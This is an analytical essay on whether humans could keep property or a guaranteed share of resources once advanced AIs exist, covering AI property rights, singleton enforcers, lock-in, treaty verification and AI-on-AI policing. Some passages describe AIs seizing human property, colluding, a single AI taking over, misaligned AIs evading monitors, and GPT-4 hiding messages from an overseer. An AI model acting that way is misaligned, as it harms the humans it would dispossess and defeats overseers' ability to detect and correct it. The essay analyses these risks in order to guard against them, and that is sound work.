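Fear of a strike by weaker AIs would deter the strongest AIs from seizing human property only if the strike would reduce output by more than the property brings in. Suppose the economy produces 100 units a year, 40 of them through the weaker AIs' work, and human property brings in 5. Seizing that property would be unprofitable if the weaker AIs responded by cutting their work by more than an eighth. But if human property brought in 50, seizing it would be profitable even if every weaker AI stopped working. Fear of a strike would therefore protect humans least at the beginning, when they owned most of the world.

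The strongest AIs might instead destroy the weaker ones and take over their computers to run copies of themselves. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap AIs may always be the best choice for simple jobs.

Sparing humans helps the A AIs only if it makes stronger AIs more likely to spare the A AIs later. If the C AIs will take whatever they can regardless, the A AIs gain nothing by sparing humans and might as well take a share of the humans' property before the C AIs take it.

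Filan points out that people today, who are in a similar position to the A AIs, kill pigs even though much stronger AIs may be coming. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about how their conduct might influence AIs, and that animals don't themselves follow a rule against killing. The first reply doesn't apply to people who work on AI risk, who have thought about it. Filan's impression is that they are more often vegetarian than other people, but that most still aren't.

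Companies might also be unwilling to build AIs they couldn't own. Assadi suggests that companies could train AIs to hand over their wages voluntarily, or that the law could give the developer a partial stake in each AI. Filan objects that a company able to train an AI to hand over its wages could probably make it safe without giving it property. Assadi expects the first AIs to be fairly easy to align but later ones to drift, and wants the law to be protecting people by then.

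### Rules that would leave humans out

AIs' fear that their own property would be taken next protects humans only if AIs have no better rule to switch to. Assadi considers three other rules they might adopt: property rights only for a single AI, only for AIs that are superb at coordinating, or for all AIs but no humans.

Assadi accepts that if one AI could quickly overpower everyone, it would have no other owners to frighten and so no reason not to steal everything. Whether this happens may depend on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If AIs do the research, software progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Assadi thinks r may recently have been about as likely to be above 1 as below it. But he puts the probability of an explosive improvement at only 5–10%, because it would happen too fast for anyone to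 build many more chips, and AIs would have to generate their own data.

Otherwise, he expects AIs to spend years working alongside people, earning wages and buying property, before they no longer need human help. His evidence is that AI abilities are uneven. When he wrote, in January 2026, AIs could solve olympiad mathematics problems but had trouble booking a flight. This supports some period of cooperation but is weak evidence about how long it would last, since AI companies work hard to close these gaps. Assadi told AXRP that even if AIs had property rights, he'd put the risk of human extinction or something similar at 5–10%, mostly because of the single-AI case, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't.

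AIs might also coordinate so well with one another that they no longer need the protection of a general rule. Assadi doubts this, because neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, and if several AIs built a machine to enforce their agreements, one of them could hide a weakness in it. He also thinks that people don't normally lose their property because they are worse at coordinating. For example, Amazon doesn't take ice cream from a man selling it on a beach, even though the company is far more sophisticated than he is.

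The ice-cream seller is safe largely because a state stronger than Amazon protects him. Amazon doesn't run the police, and many voters run businesses like his. Humans would be in his position only if something more powerful than the AIs enforced the law on humans' behalf.

Yudkowsky and Soares focus on the possibility that AIs would respect only one another's property. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another online supplement to their book, they note that nobody who sees a man take eggs from his hen concludes that he will rob his neighbours. They argue that AIs could likewise regard humans as outside the law's protection without trusting each other any less. And if AIs could read one another's minds, they would not need to judge each other's honesty by how they treated humans.

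They also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let the mice make all the big decisions by running across a board. The humans there would very likely change the laws, though nobody could say when.

Assadi relies on a real difference between humans and hens. A hen never legally owned her eggs, whereas humans would start as owners on the same registers as everyone else, and AIs would have to remove them from those registers. But the mice also began as owners, and it's hard to believe that the humans in the city would keep the arrangement for fear of undermining their own property rights.

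If AIs robbed humans on the grounds that humans were useless, every AI that might one day be useless would have cause to worry, but none would if the only grounds were that humans weren't AIs. Assadi points out that the line between those who are protected and those who aren't can move. The pastor Martin Niemöller began as a supporter of Hitler and turned against the regime only when it extended its persecution to Christians of Jewish ancestry. But some lines last. For generations before the American Civil War, slaveholders' property was secure under laws that prevented enslaved people from owning anything.

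The line between humans and AIs would be easier to move if there were many cases in between, such as digital copies of human brains or firms run jointly by people and AIs. Assadi also thinks that denying AIs property would sharpen the line by leaving them with a common grievance and nothing to lose. So giving them property rights could make an alliance of all AIs against all humans less likely, even if it did little to protect humans once one had formed.

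Filan also worries that one theft could set off others. If 200 AIs each had only a 0.5% chance of attempting a theft, the chance that at least one would try is 63%. Assadi replies that the other AIs might punish the thief to protect the system. They would then be enforcing humans' property rights, and they would need to care more about the precedent than about getting a share of what the thief had taken.

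### How owners could lose everything lawfully

AIs could come to own nearly all wealth without stealing any of it. Under both proposals, they would keep at least some of their wages, and people would no longer fully own the machines that did the work. Assadi expects AIs to control most property eventually, whatever humans do. Suppose humans start with 90% of all wealth and both sides earn 8% a year. AIs reinvest the full 8%, while humans spend three percentage points and reinvest the other five. The human share falls to 35% after one century and 3% after two.

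Human wealth would still have grown 17,000-fold, so nobody need be poorer. But people would lose out if AIs outbid them for things whose supply can't grow as fast, such as land and energy. Suppose a household earns $40,000 a year and spends $2,000 of it on energy. If AIs bid the price up twentyfold and the household's income stayed the same, the same energy would cost its entire income. Anyone who owned a power station would gain from that price rise, so a direct share of the land and energy people need would protect them much better than a pension fixed in dollars.

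Land taxes could force out even people who own their land. A 1% annual tax on a plot worth $200,000 is $2,000. If AIs want the plot for a factory and its value rises to $20 million, the tax rises to $200,000, and an owner living on $40,000 a year will have to sell or borrow. Selling would bring in about $20 million, though that might not buy much if every other habitable place had risen in price too. If enough owners sold, humans would sell off the Earth's land without anyone breaking the law.

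Native Americans lost land in a similar way after 1887, when Congress began dividing reservations into individual plots and opening much of the remainder to settlers. Once the owners had full title, they could sell their plots and had to pay tax on them. Many lost their land to buyers, creditors or tax collectors. Native holdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934.

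Whoever makes the rules can also change them. When India became independent, its princes gave up their states in return for yearly payments that the new constitution guaranteed. In 1971, parliament amended the constitution and abolished the payments. Company directors could do something similar with less public notice. Where the law allowed it, they could issue nine cheap new shares to AI investors for every existing share, which would shrink a human stake of 10% to 1%.

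Much would therefore depend on whether AIs could vote, and Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on this. Without political rights, AIs might fear that human governments would tax away everything they earned. If AIs had those rights, they could tax humans just as heavily, and they might soon outnumber them. Salib and Goldstein observe that governments seldom tax foreign companies so heavily, because the governments would lose the benefits of doing business with them. This would not protect humans who had nothing left to sell.

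People who controlled obedient AI could use all these methods too. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work could tax away their savings without confiscating anything. If Assadi's reasoning applies to a group of such people, they might hold back because each would depend on the others to respect his own property. But they could easily agree on a rule that protected large fortunes and not small ones.

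Ordinary ownership is therefore too weak a guarantee. The human share would have to be exempt from taxes and forced sale, and whoever made ordinary laws would need to lack the power to remove those exemptions.

### How stronger societies have treated weaker owners

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks seized Russia's industry, requisitioned crops and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. According to the figures he gave AXRP, industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd (now St Petersburg) lost almost 60% of their people. The First World War and the civil war caused part of this. The Bolsheviks were taking from the people who ran the factories and grew the food, so their failure is good evidence that an economy collapses if workers can't keep what they produce.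 It is little evidence of what would happen if property were seized from owners who produce nothing.

Japan's land reform after the Second World War is a closer comparison. The government made landlords sell about a third of the country's farmland, mostly to the tenants who worked it, for fixed payments that inflation soon made almost worthless. Farming did not collapse, and the economy grew rapidly for the next two decades. An occupying army backed the policy, so it doesn't show that a society would do this without outside pressure. But it suggests that a government can take property from idle owners without frightening people who work.

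On AXRP, Assadi argues that even much stronger societies rarely took everything from the people they conquered. Many Indian royal houses kept lands and titles under British rule, and Aztec royals became Spanish nobles. After the Mongols conquered northern China, some of them proposed killing the inhabitants and turning the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. These cases show that conquerors often have good reasons for restraint, but the reasons were that the conquered could pay taxes or help to govern, which humans might no longer be able to do for an AI.

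Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which taking everything was profitable. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost some of its technology, though historians dispute how much. Assadi says that when the British arrived in the early nineteenth century, they found no central authority to negotiate with. Settlers took the land and killed many of the people. The colonial government exiled about 200 survivors to Flinders Island in the 1830s, and by 1847 only 47 were left there. Many Tasmanians today are descended from the exiles' relatives who lived elsewhere.

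Assadi considers the case special because the gap in technology was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Filan expects the gap between humans and AIs to become at least as large. Assadi agrees that it may, but he thinks humans and AIs will have shared a legal system for a long time by then. The Tasmanian case doesn't show whether that would help, because the Tasmanians never had a shared legal system to rely on.

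The Cherokees lost their land despite winning legal protection for it. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they would need only about a tenth of their land, and the United States could acquire the rest through partly coerced sales. Many Cherokees became farmers, and the nation adopted a government modelled on the American one. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Within a few years, the federal government drove the Cherokees out under the Treaty of New Echota, which most of them had never accepted.

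Assadi blames the removal on Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that it was against America's own interests, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and fought harder. That may be true, which is a reason to think a cleverer strong party would have behaved better. But Jefferson's policy, which Assadi considers the rational one, would still have taken about nine-tenths of the land.

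The removal is also a fairly direct test of whether other owners fear that their property will be taken next. Georgia gave Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery, and they were eager to have it. They don't seem to have worried that the state would later take their land too, and the American land market kept growing.

New Zealand's history shows that a promise between unequal peoples can fail for a century and still have value. In the Treaty of Waitangi, signed in 1840, the British Crown guaranteed Māori undisturbed possession of their lands for as long as they wished to keep them. After the wars of the 1860s, the colonial government confiscated large areas. A new land court also replaced communal ownership with titles that individuals could sell, and they often sold to pay the costs of going to court. In 1877, a judge dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity". Māori owned most of the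 North Island in 1860 and less than a tenth of it by 1939.

In 1975, after years of Māori protest, New Zealand's parliament set up a tribunal to hear claims under the Treaty of Waitangi. Governments have since returned some land and agreed to settlements worth more than NZ$2 billion, a small part of what Māori lost. Māori had a written promise to appeal to, but they could make use of it because they were still voters, workers and neighbours of the people who had broken it. Humans with no vote and no work to offer would need someone else to enforce their claim.

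## What kind of enforcer could bind every other party

A promise to humans may fail even if everyone who made it keeps it. Suppose AI-run industry doubles every year when its owners reinvest everything. A group of AIs holds 99% of that industry and gives humans a tenth of what it produces. Humans consume their tenth, so the group's industry grows by 90% a year instead of 100%. One AI outside the group holds the other 1%, gives humans nothing and reinvests everything. It overtakes the group after about 90 years without stealing anything, and it can then take whatever humans have. An AI that arrived later and started with a thousandth of all industry would need about 135 years. Governments that control obedient AI would face the same problem if one of them stayed outside the agreement.

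The enforcer of a guarantee therefore has to bind parties that never signed it, including some that don't exist yet.

### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

A singleton is a world order with one highest decision-making power. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that if open competition would eventually eliminate the kinds of beings we value, only a singleton could save them.

One of his examples concerns people who exist as software after their brains are scanned. To save effort, some of them hand over their arithmetic, then their use of language and finally their decisions to specialised programs. Those who keep doing these things themselves fall behind. The economy may end up enormous but contain nobody who is conscious. Humans living on a guaranteed share would fall behind in a similar way, because they would spend resources on living that their competitors would use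 to grow.

Bostrom doubts that anyone could stop ruthless competitors from arising, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up all leisure to get ahead. He would rather change the incentives, for instance by taxing such competitors and subsidising everyone else. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, and it might drop the policy once it foresaw the consequences. A singleton could keep the policy because it has no rivals.

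The enforcer could be a world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code so widely shared that people everywhere enforced it. It could leave most of life alone and intervene only when something threatened its basic laws.

Slower growth is a good reason to want a singleton only if humans ask for a large share. If the AIs in the opening example gave humans a billionth of their output instead of a tenth, the outsider would need more than nine billion years to overtake them. With a share that small, the greater danger is an outsider that gets ahead in some other way, perhaps with a new weapon, and then takes the share by force.

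Bostrom also considers what might happen if nobody planned a singleton. Coalitions might fight over resources, and beings able to scan one another's minds might bind themselves permanently to one side. Weaker beings could bargain for a place in a coalition before it won and be safe afterwards. The winning coalition would itself be a singleton, though the war would have caused heavy losses. Humans could join a coalition only if it still wanted their help.

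### How a singleton might arise

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi surveys ways people might stop competition from deciding their future, as it has before. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they took the land because there were more of them. A world government could prevent a similar outcome, as might close cooperation between states or technology that made defence much easier than attack.

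States could form a world government voluntarily by handing powers to international bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and can withhold that help from a country it believes is building a bomb, but it can't use force. Assadi also warns against considering only the institutions that exist now. Someone in the year 600 wondering which state would come to rule the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

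One country might instead conquer the rest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar jump could raise China or the United States from 15% to perhaps 95%. If only one country could shoot down nuclear missiles, it might not need that growth to conquer the others. But a coalition with nuclear weapons and only 5% of world output might still have considerable leverage over the rest.

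Small communities sometimes enforce agreements without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved one spot along each day, and policed the system themselves. But any fisherman could see whether someone had taken his spot, and he was about as strong as the man who had taken it. Neither would be true of humans dealing with a superintelligence.

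Humans would do best if defence had a strong advantage, because they'd need no enforcer if they could hold the Earth against anybody. The Andaman Islanders kept hunting and gathering because for a very long time farmers had no ships that could reach them. Assadi thinks it's unclear whether future technology will eventually favour defence.

He suggests a simple way to combine one's guesses. Someone might give a world government a 50% chance, close cooperation a 30% chance if there is no world government, and strong defences a 20% chance if there is neither. That person should put the chance that competition will shape the future at 28% or more (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8). The risk to a guarantee would be higher, since a world government might have no interest in protecting the human share.

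### A dominant AI, and how long its goals could last

The simplest enforcer is a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage. It would watch anyone who might build weapons or rival AIs, and it could stop a breach by force. But it would probably also be the one making the promise to humans. No one else could enforce that promise, so the guarantee would depend on whether the AI could keep its word and whether its goals stayed the same.

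Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AIs could run an institution that faithfully pursued almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, that someone has solved a limited version of the alignment problem, and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. The paper argues only that this is possible, and leaves open how likely it is.

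Past regimes have fallen because rulers died, soldiers changed sides, foreigners invaded or new technology changed people's values. AI officials wouldn't age, and they wouldn't rebel if they shared the institution's goals. An institution with no rival of equal power would face no threat of invasion. It could keep copies of its founding goals in many places, perhaps as complete minds that could judge cases the founders never imagined. Error-correcting codes, which detect and repair damaged data, would make accidental changes to the copies extremely unlikely.

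Drift is a harder problem, because an AI has to learn in order to act, and what it learns might change what it wants. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision, or ask several copies to vote. If each copy independently gets one decision in 100 wrong, a majority of five gets only about one in 100,000 wrong. Voting doesn't help if all the copies share a flaw, so the institution might give them different summaries of the case and have less informed copies question better informed ones. An institution that feared drift enough could forbid new philosophy or even halt technological progress.

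Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing goals and resisting attack solid, but they are less sure about alignment and drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth and is willing to stagnate. Even then, to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its risk of failure to about one in ten million a year, and no human institution has come close to that.

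They think the alignment problem would be easier for such an institution than for most developers, because it would need AIs of only roughly human ability and could ban any stronger ones it didn't trust. This is reassuring only if the institution becomes dominant before anyone builds a superintelligence with goals of its own, because human-level AIs would be little use after that.

An institution that could bind every other party would have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution, and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Finnveden and colleagues cite 2022 prices at which computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one AI guard for each of the world's 8.3 billion people would cost about $730 trillion a year, roughly six times world output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade.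 Enforcing a guarantee would mostly mean watching AIs instead of people. A guard may not understand what a cleverer AI is doing, so the institution might have to keep the best AI for itself. Finnveden and colleagues' main remaining worry is hacking, which might do worldwide damage if one institution ran everything.

Distance makes enforcement slower. If a colony 100 light-years away broke the guarantee, the enforcer would learn of it a century later and need at least another century to respond. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could send out only colonists with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, and could require them to build the same desire into anything they created. It could delay expanding until it knew how to do this reliably. With a billion colonies, though, even a one-in-a-billion chance of defection in each would make at least one defection more likely than not, so the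 other colonies would have to be able to contain it.

### A dominant state or alliance

People who control obedient AI could also enforce a guarantee. A dominant state, for example, could inspect other countries' data centres and use sanctions or force against any country that broke the rules. But nothing would bind the state itself, and its next ruler might not care about the guarantee.

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification for how a state's AI should behave. However, current training sometimes fails to produce the specified behaviour, and attackers can trick today's models with specially designed inputs. Foreign governments would also need a way to check what the AI would do, which is an unsolved technical problem.

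*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out their government's instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. If the treaty protected humans' land, and a country's army, police and tax office consisted of such agents, a ruler who wanted to take that land would have nobody to carry out the order. This would be an improvement on a paper treaty, which soldiers can ignore. But the ruler might train replacement agents without this rule, so the existing agents would also have to refuse to help with that and be able to stop anyone else who tried.

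An alliance has some protection against a single bad ruler. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until AI development could proceed safely. As long as it held, the coalition could keep a superintelligent outsider from appearing, but it would not reserve any resources for humans.

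Such a coalition would need to catch well-funded cheats in order to hold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that verification and enforcement should make violations many times harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take over 25 years. That delay would be long enough for a temporary halt, but a guarantee has to last indefinitely. The coalition could also break up, or its members might agree to divide the human share among themselves.

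### Rivals that punish small breaches

Two great powers might each prefer a guaranteed share of future resources to a gamble on winning everything, but they have no higher authority to hold them to a deal. Forethought's essay on early agreements suggests that they could grow at the same pace, so that neither ever gained a decisive lead, and retaliate whenever the other took slightly more than its share. This requires that each side can see how strong the other is, that both care enough about the future, and that no single breach can decide the contest.

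Suppose a power gains 3 units this year from a small breach, then loses 1 unit to retaliation in every later year. If it values a unit next year at δ times a unit now, the total loss is worth δ/(1 − δ) units now. That is at least 3 when δ is 0.75 or more, so a reasonably patient power won't cheat. But if a breach would give it control of the whole world, the loser couldn't retaliate, and even a very patient power would have no reason to hold back.

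The United States and the Soviet Union policed their arms treaties with satellites and inspections. They also limited their missile defences, so that both remained vulnerable and neither had much to gain by attacking. Each future power could similarly leave the others some means of disabling its AI.

Secret growth is the most obvious way for this arrangement to fail. If both powers agree to let their industry double once a year, a hidden site that starts at 1% of their size and doubles every month will catch up in a little over seven months. An annual inspection could easily come too late. A technology that gave one side a decisive advantage might also need much less industry than the other side has, and be much easier to hide.

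The powers could limit the deal to resources they expected to use within 20 years and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. An expiry date limits the damage from bad terms, but whichever side is stronger when the deal expires will get better terms next time. Both sides may therefore start racing to become stronger well before then, and the original deal may collapse.

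A balance of power protects the powers that belong to it. Humans with no force of their own would be safe only if each power treated robbing them as a breach and was willing to fight over it. This is true whether the powers are AIs or governments with obedient AI. If two powers would both gain by splitting the human share, neither has a reason to punish the other for taking half.

AI systems might be able to collude without discussing it. In a case Hammond and colleagues describe, German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices automatically, and profit margins rose by 28% where only two stations competed. The programs had apparently learned not to undercut each other, which can happen without anyone intending it.

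### Machines that punish their own side

Retaliation could also be automatic. Forethought compares AI that would strike back at a cheat to the Soviet Dead Hand, but expects the AI to be able to match its response to the size of the breach. Each party could also build a similar system that would damage its own economy or weapons if that party broke the deal.

Suppose a government could gain 100 units by taking the human share, but its own machines would then destroy 150 units of what it owned. It would be better off keeping its promise. But if it had more than a one-in-three chance of disabling the machines first, its expected loss would fall below 100 units, and it could expect to gain by breaking the promise. Other parties would need to be able to check that the machines worked as described and that the government had no secret way to turn them off. An AI with goals of its own would be even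 harder to check, particularly if it had designed the machines.

States could also pay a deposit that they would lose if they broke the agreement, an idea Assadi takes from research on environmental treaties. The deposit would have to be worth more than a state would gain by breaking the agreement, and its holder would have to be able to keep it from the strongest party in the world.

An automatic penalty could also be built into the chips that run AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding mechanisms to these chips that would act as a trusted third party between states. The mechanisms could show that a country was following the rules without revealing its secrets, and could enforce the rules automatically if states chose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a simpler version in which the chips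 only provide evidence and the states themselves retaliate.

Chips of this kind could help a weak party catch a strong one while governments still know where most chips come from. They would do nothing about ordinary chips made in a secret factory, and a superintelligence might find flaws the designers missed. The chips also restrict how an AI computes, which is only indirectly connected to whether it takes people's land.

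Automatic punishment can go wrong quickly. In 2003, an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane over Iraq and killed both people on board. Hammond and colleagues note that the operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it. People overseeing an enforcer far more intelligent than themselves would presumably be even more inclined to trust it.

### An enforcer that rivals build together

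The rivals could build one enforcer together instead of relying on each other's machines. Forethought imagines the United States and China creating an impartial, AI-run military to enforce their deal and otherwise keep order. A human army like this has never been feasible, because every government would try to gain control of an army able to beat all the others. An AI force might have no interests beyond the terms its makers gave it, and if they designed it together, each could in principle check that it was hard to tamper with. Finnveden and colleagues likewise think groups with different values might be able to solve their commitment problems by designing AIs to pursue a compromise and giving them enough military power to enforce it.

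Hidden flaws are the main difficulty, because each side has a reason to plant one. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, whose entrants had to write an inspection program with a hidden flaw. The program was meant to confirm that an object was a nuclear weapon before a country got credit for dismantling it. The winning entry covertly changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with hardly any nuclear material could pass as a weapon. A country could have used it to get credit for disarming while keeping its warheads.

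That was ordinary code that people could read. A flaw in an AI model would be harder to find, and might affect its behaviour in only one rare situation. If one of the builders was a superintelligence, humans would have little hope of checking its contribution, so they would have to help build the enforcer while they could still understand every builder's work.

The LessWrong essay *freeing thucydides* is more optimistic about whether leaders would agree to all this. It predicts that by then they will already trust AIs to run much of their armies and economies, and that those AIs could negotiate, explain and perhaps enforce the deal. It argues that the deal wouldn't have to be completely trustworthy, only better than starting a war or falling hopelessly behind within months. That seems a fair prediction of what frightened leaders might accept, but it is much less comforting for everybody else,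 since an agreement can be better than war for two governments and still leave their citizens with nothing.

Rivals could also merge gradually. European states combined their trade policies, and many adopted a single currency, partly to make war between them less likely. If each rival's army needed parts and software from the other to operate, neither could easily attack. Forethought is unsure whether any of these methods would work but is more hopeful than not, and thinks they could support one another.

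### AIs that police one another

If no single enforcer exists, a large population of AIs might police itself. Mohseni shows when such policing would work, using a model in which AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep.

An aligned AI in this model leaves humans a share x of its resources and keeps 1 − x. A misaligned AI leaves them nothing, but monitors detect it with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources, so it keeps 1 − σq on average. The misaligned AIs spread if they keep more than the others, which happens whenever

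σq < x

The expected penalty must therefore be at least as large as the share that other AIs leave to humans. If that share is 0.1 and a misaligned AI loses half its resources when caught, monitors have to catch at least one in five misaligned AIs.

The monitors may themselves be AIs from the same population, and misaligned ones can't be relied on to report each other. If a fraction z of all AIs is misaligned, Mohseni sets the chance of detection at q₀(1 − z), where q₀ is the chance when misaligned AIs are very rare. This creates a tipping point at

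z† = 1 − x/(σq₀)

With x = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and q₀ = 0.4, the tipping point is 1 − 0.1/0.2, or one half.

| Misaligned AIs in the population | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.396 | 0.198 | They die out |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.15 | They die out |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 | Their share stays the same |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.05 | They take over |

If the monitors came from outside the population and still caught 40% of misaligned AIs, those AIs would die out even if they started as 75% of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends outside monitors, but outsiders who can still understand the AIs they monitor are hard to find. If more capable AIs were harder to catch and q₀ fell to 0.2, the tipping point would drop to zero, and a few misaligned AIs would be enough to start a takeover.

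A small promised share is much easier to police. If aligned AIs left humans 1% instead of 10%, the tipping point would rise from 50% to 95%. Developers who retire a badly behaved AI and customers who stop using it can also penalize it as effectively as a police force, and their choices largely determine which AIs spread today. The model becomes more worrying when AIs decide which AIs to copy.

AI monitors might also help the AIs they are supposed to watch. In an experiment reported by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. Nobody had trained either model to do this.

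One generous AI wouldn't solve the problem. Mohseni points out that if several AIs care about humans, each would prefer that the others support humans. The AIs that do so grow more slowly than those that don't. If even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls until people are no better off than before AI, or worse off. An enforcer could prevent this by making every AI contribute, much as a government collects taxes instead of relying on donations.

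### What could restrain the enforcer

Any enforcer that can stop every AI and every government can also take the human share for itself. Bostrom warned that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that binding commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone but can also make threats more effective. Someone who captured the enforcer could use it to threaten the people it was supposed to protect.

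The founders could limit the enforcer to a narrow job, such as guarding the Earth and a fixed supply of energy. This would reduce the number of decisions it could get wrong, but it would reduce the enforcer's power much less, because the enforcer would still have to find and defeat any AI able to take those things.

Humans could also build several enforcers. Suppose each of three enforcers has an independent 5% chance of turning against humans within a century. If any two can overrule the third, the chance that humans face a hostile majority is about 0.7%. Requiring all three to agree before acting would cut the chance of a joint attack to about 0.01%, but would leave a 14% chance that at least one had turned and could block enforcement. The two-out-of-three rule looks better if the risks are independent. But enforcers trained by the same method might easily share a flaw, and even enforcers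 without a shared flaw might collude.

Mistakes in individual cases are easier to limit. An enforcer that judged a million suspected breaches a year and got one in ten million wrong would still punish 100,000 innocent parties over a million years. It should therefore start with small penalties and allow time for an appeal, at least when a delay wouldn't let the suspect win outright.

Mistakes in the terms are harder to correct safely. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that its founders approved of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Forethought proposes that people making private deals could agree to cancel them if a later AI model judged the deals badly conceived. A guarantee could contain a similar clause, but then an AI that wanted the human share would only have to win the vote or influence the model. Long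 waiting periods and a rule that humans must consent to any reduction would make this harder but not impossible, since a superintelligence might be very good at obtaining consent.

The objection is serious, because an enforcer that humans can easily correct is also easier for somebody else to capture, but it doesn't show that having no enforcer would be safer. If a superintelligence with no concern for humans is likely to arise anyway, humans may lose everything without an enforcer. The case for an enforcer is much weaker if defence turns out to be easy, or if AIs remain evenly matched and dependent on people for a long time.

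Founders who were unsure could begin with an enforcer meant to last a few decades and extend its term as they learned more. Finnveden and colleagues think this would take fewer resources and be less rash than fixing everything at once. The founders could make the human share permanent from the start and let only the enforcer's powers expire. But when the term ended, the enforcer would be the strongest party in the world, and it would give up its powers only if it still wanted to follow the rules.

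## Promises from the governments and companies that control AI

Suppose alignment succeeds and every powerful AI system does what its owners tell it. Most people will own little or no AI, so whether they keep their land and savings will depend on a few governments and companies. They will need a promise from the people who run those institutions rather than from the AI.

### Why the owners might stop sharing

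Governments look after people partly because healthy, educated people are useful to them. Suppose a government spends $1,000 on a child's schooling, which adds $4,000 to the child's lifetime earnings, and the government collects 30% of that, or $1,200, in tax. If AI later does nearly all paid work and the same schooling adds only $500, the government gets back $150. It may still want to pay for schools, but closing them would now save it money.

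Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse" in their 2025 essay series of that name. The term extends the idea of the resource curse, in which rulers who live on oil revenue have little reason to invest in their people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a less deliberate process that requires no plot against the public. Companies and ministries replace staff with AI because it is cheaper, and each replacement removes someone who might have gone on strike or refused an order. A state that draws most of its taxes from AI companies also has a reason to write laws that suit them, which helps them grow further.

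History gives some support to the idea that rulers share when they have to. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes the welfare state as a response to the threat of socialist revolution after industrialisation. Carvalho argues that if rich and powerful people stopped depending on workers, they would have a reason to undo the reforms of the twentieth century and no reason to support a basic income. A company that supplied most of a country's AI might even be able to threaten to withhold it from the public, as striking workers withhold their labour. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and he thinks competition policy could help prevent it.

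### What might still hold them to a promise

Pensioners are a fairly good counterexample. In most rich countries they do little paid work and no fighting, yet governments are very careful with their pensions because pensioners vote. People who lost their jobs to AI could protect their incomes by voting too.

But votes work only if the loser of an election leaves office. A president who wanted to stay has always needed officials, police and soldiers to help him, and some of them might refuse. If AI did their jobs and obeyed the president, nobody would be left to refuse. So while human soldiers and officials were still needed, voters would have to settle whom the AI obeys when a president and a court disagree.

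Norway was a democracy with independent courts long before it discovered its large oilfields in 1969, and the oil did not undo either. This suggests that countries with good institutions before AI takes over most work might keep them too. The comparison is slightly too optimistic, because oil revenue never allowed Norway's government to police the country without Norwegian officers, as AI might.

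Other owners of capital could also restrain the people who control AI. AI companies need land and electricity that belong to others, and pension funds own shares in many large companies. These owners all want courts that protect property. People with small savings could benefit from the same courts until the largest owners found a rule that protected only themselves.

This reply seems right about the early years in countries where courts already rule against governments and governments obey. Many people live in countries where that isn't true, and voting in their own country gives them no claim on an AI company in another.

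### A deal between the United States and China

Governments may also want promises from each other. Forethought's essay on early agreements gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Both expect that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Each has an even chance of winning.

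The example assumes that both governments care about the order of magnitude of what they own, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. In mathematical terms, the value of r units is log₁₀(r). The value of the gamble is then

½ × log₁₀(10,000) + ½ × log₁₀(1) = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2

A guaranteed 100 units also has a value of 2, so each side should accept any guaranteed share above 100. An even split would give each side 5,000.

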